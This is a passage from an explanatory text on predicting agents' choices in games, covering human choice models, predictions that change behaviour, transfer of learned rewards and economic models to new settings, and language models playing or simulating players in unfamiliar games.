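How well people choose also depends on the game. For *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) collected 93,460 decisions from 4,900 people in 2,416 two-player games with two actions per player. The players received no feedback and changed partners after every game, so they couldn't develop conventions.

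Zhu and colleagues scored each model on a scale where random guessing gets 0% and a neural network trained on the same kind of data gets 100%.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 24% |
| One step of reasoning about the other player, with quantal response errors and risk aversion | 82% |
| Two steps of reasoning, with error rates that depend on the game | 96% |
| Steps of reasoning and error rates that both depend on the game | 97% |

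The low score for Nash equilibrium seems to conflict with the results of Külpmann and Kuzmics, but they allowed for risk aversion and used games where players should randomise. By contrast, every game in this experiment had at least one equilibrium in which no player randomises.

Much of the improvement from 82% to 97% came from letting people's own error rates vary. People made more mistakes in games that required more steps of reasoning or had harder trade-offs. In a second experiment with 500 new games, an index of these difficulties also predicted how long people took and how unsure they felt, though the correlations were weak (0.23 and 0.24).

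An observer who learns a rationality parameter in easy games will therefore be too confident in hard ones. Suppose one action has a payoff 1 higher than the other. A player chooses it 88% of the time with a parameter of 2, and 62% of the time with a parameter of 0.5. Predicting 88% when the truth is 62% has a log loss of 1.27 bits, which is worse than the 1 bit from predicting 50%. Likewise, κ should be above 1 when the new game is harder.

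The observer could try to find the right choice model by comparing several on the data. Healy and Park, in *Model Selection Accuracy in Behavioral Game Theory*, simulated such comparisons for one-shot games, using data generated by a known model. Many models made identical predictions, so the comparison could not single out one of them. Even with only two candidates, cross-validation, which tests each model on data held back from fitting, sometimes picked the wrong one. This was often because a model was fitted as if players never made mistakes, and then failed on held-back data that contained mistakes.

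### Agents who know the prediction

In the earlier example of a smuggler and a patrol, the smuggler takes the highway 62.5% of the time. Suppose an observer gives this prediction to the patrol, which then always watches the highway. The smuggler notices and takes the highway only 27% of the time. The original prediction now has a log loss of 1.22 bits, which is worse than the 1 bit from giving each route a 50% chance.

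The observer can treat the patrol as a player who knows the prediction. If the patrol always responds optimally and the smuggler still makes mistakes, the only stable outcome is for the smuggler to take the highway half the time and the patrol to watch it three quarters of the time. A prediction of 50% therefore remains correct after the patrol sees it. But to calculate it, the observer must know the smuggler's actual reward weights and rationality parameter, and how the patrol will use the prediction.

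A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. If a trusted forecaster in Chicken announces that Ann will go straight and Bob will swerve, both drivers have a reason to do as predicted. The same is true if the forecaster announces the reverse. Either forecast would be correct, but its accuracy is not evidence that the model behind it is good. An announcement that both will swerve makes itself false, because each driver then does better by going straight, and they crash.

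The agents in the tests of MaxEnt ICE never saw its predictions, so the tests don't show how large these effects are. The effects are probably small when a city keeps its traffic forecast private and larger when a navigation app shows the forecast to every driver.

### New opponents

Fu and colleagues show how a prediction can fail when the other agents change. They gave their method a single equilibrium of Chicken, in which one driver swerves and the other stays. The learned rewards reproduced this behaviour with no regret. But the rewards for the first driver were 0.255 for swerving and −0.245 for staying, no matter what the other driver did, and the second driver's rewards showed a similar preference for staying. The inferred game has no conflict, and its rewards contain the same error as the earlier conclusion that Bob likes swerving.

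Fu and colleagues prove that their method satisfies strong rationality in one-shot games, up to a small error, so strong rationality doesn't prevent this failure. They propose a stricter condition for learned rewards. Each agent's best achievable reward must be nearly the same under the learned rewards as under the true ones, whatever the other agents do. One way to meet this condition is to observe the same agent with many opponents. Another is to allow so few possible rewards that the right one can be identified from the agent's behaviour.

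Fu and colleagues tested the second option in a simulated auction with four bidders, where the highest bidder wins and pays their bid. The method learned the first bidder's reward from one auction. They then lowered the average value that each of the three rivals places on the item by 1, and measured how much the first bidder would earn by following the learned reward. The percentages compare each result with that of a bidder who knows the true reward.

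| What the bidder uses | Payoff with old rivals | Payoff with new rivals |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.257 | 0.464 |
| Learned value of the item (one number) | 0.252 (98%) | 0.458 (99%) |
| Learned reward, as a neural network | 0.223 (87%) | 0.366 (79%) |
| Copy of the old bidding strategy | 0.208 (81%) | 0.386 (83%) |

The one-number model did almost as well as the true reward against both sets of rivals, while the neural network fell further behind when the rivals changed. Learning a reward does not guarantee better transfer than copying behaviour. The neural network reward earned slightly less than the model that copied behaviour, although the copying model's results varied too much between runs to be sure which did better.

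The test favours the one-number model because the true reward had exactly the form the model assumed. It also measures earnings rather than prediction accuracy, and a bidder can earn nearly the maximum with a somewhat different strategy.

In a separate test where the game stayed the same, one simulated agent tried to reach a landmark while another tried to push it away. Copying had a regret of 0.032 and the method of Fu and colleagues had 0.067, compared with 41 for random behaviour. All the methods did well enough that learning rewards brought no advantage until something changed.

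### Structured and flexible models

The largest comparison of this kind concerns lotteries, not games. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2025) used data from 44 groups of people in 14 earlier papers. The participants had stated what guaranteed amount of money they would consider as good as a given lottery. Andrews and colleagues fitted each model to one group's answers and used it to predict another's.

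The researchers compared two economic models with two flexible machine-learning methods. Expected utility theory has one parameter, for attitude to risk. Prospect theory has four, which also describe how people treat losses and distort probabilities. The machine-learning methods, random forests and kernel regression, assume nothing specific about how people choose.

Within a single group, both flexible methods predicted better than the economic models in 38 of the 44 cases, but the difference was small. Prospect theory's error was on average 6% higher than the random forest's. Between groups, the economic models did better. The random forest often predicted as well as prospect theory, but its largest errors were much larger. A 2023 version of the paper by Andrews and colleagues divides each model's error by that of the best model fitted directly to the new group. In the middle 90% of cases,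 this ratio ranged from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest.

The flexible methods had more trouble with new lotteries than with new people. When Andrews and colleagues used only groups that had faced the same lotteries, the flexible methods and the economic models transferred about equally well. When the lotteries were entirely different, the economic models had an even larger advantage. The flexible methods' disadvantage shrank when they could train on three groups instead of one.

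This suggests that structure should matter most when the game itself changes, such as when a city builds a new road. The routing test fits this, since MaxEnt ICE's lead over the logistic model was largest for the new highway. The neural network result from Zhu and colleagues is also compatible with it, because the network did better than the established theories on games from the same generator as its training games.

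Wu (2026), one of the paper's authors, calls the evidence "suggestive" in a later thesis. The evidence is also limited because choosing a lottery involves no other players, so a model can't fail by predicting the wrong equilibrium. In a game, the structured model could assign very high probability to the wrong equilibrium.

Andrews and colleagues also offer a way to estimate how badly a prediction might fail. The observer collects data from $n$ settings, fits the model to $r$ of them at a time, and records the errors on each of the others. If the next setting is like the earlier ones, its error falls within the middle 90% of these errors with a probability of at least

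$$0.9 \cdot \frac{n - r}{n + 1}.$$

With 44 groups and $r = 1$, this is 86%. With five road networks, as in the routing test, it would be only 60%.

A planned change, such as closing a bridge, usually differs from the earlier settings. Andrews and colleagues suggest using pairs of data sets from before and after similar changes. A city could collect traffic records from other cities that closed a bridge and predict the traffic after each closure from the traffic before it. It could then use the errors in those predictions to judge its own forecast.

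An observer can combine structured and flexible models. *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (2025) describes BEAST-GB, a model that combines a psychological theory of choice with machine learning. It predicted decisions in new experimental settings better than direct generalisation from earlier data did.

### Language models in unfamiliar games

Recent experiments have tested transfer with language models. The experiment closest to the methods described here is in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), which estimates a model's preferences and errors together in one game and uses them to predict its choices in another. The models were instructed to play characters with particular preferences. The benchmark used these preferences, under the assumption that the models acted on them perfectly.

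The transferred estimates usually predicted individual choices as well as the benchmark or better, although they used neither the instructions nor any data from the new game. This supports modelling preferences and mistakes together. But the results depended on the games. Estimates from a game about trying to avert a shared loss always predicted the overall outcome of another game better than the benchmark did. Estimates from a game about sharing a limited resource always did worse than the benchmark at predicting overall outcomes in a game about contributing to a shared good.

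*Strategy, Not Payoffs* (2026) examines how training a language model on one game affects its play in another. The pair of games explained 77.1% of the variation in the results, and the choice of language model explained 2.8%. A simple description of each game's equilibria predicted the effect for games left out of the analysis. This description included how much a player's best action depends on what the opponent does. Descriptions based on the payoffs predicted the effect only for new pairings of games already in the data. Games with similar payoffs can require quite different behaviour, as happened in Chicken when one payoff fell from 1 to 0.25.

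Language models that simulate people have given less encouraging results. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026) gives the models profiles based on how people behaved in one family of games. Features that were useful in the first games were mostly useful in new games from the same family, but some profiles made the simulations worse overall when applied to a different family.

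The worst result came from a profile based on an outguessing game in which two players each ask for 11 to 20 units of money and get a bonus for asking for exactly one less than the other. The models scored −68.0 when they used this profile to simulate people contributing to a shared good, far below a baseline that used no information about the people and clearly worse than the same models without a profile.
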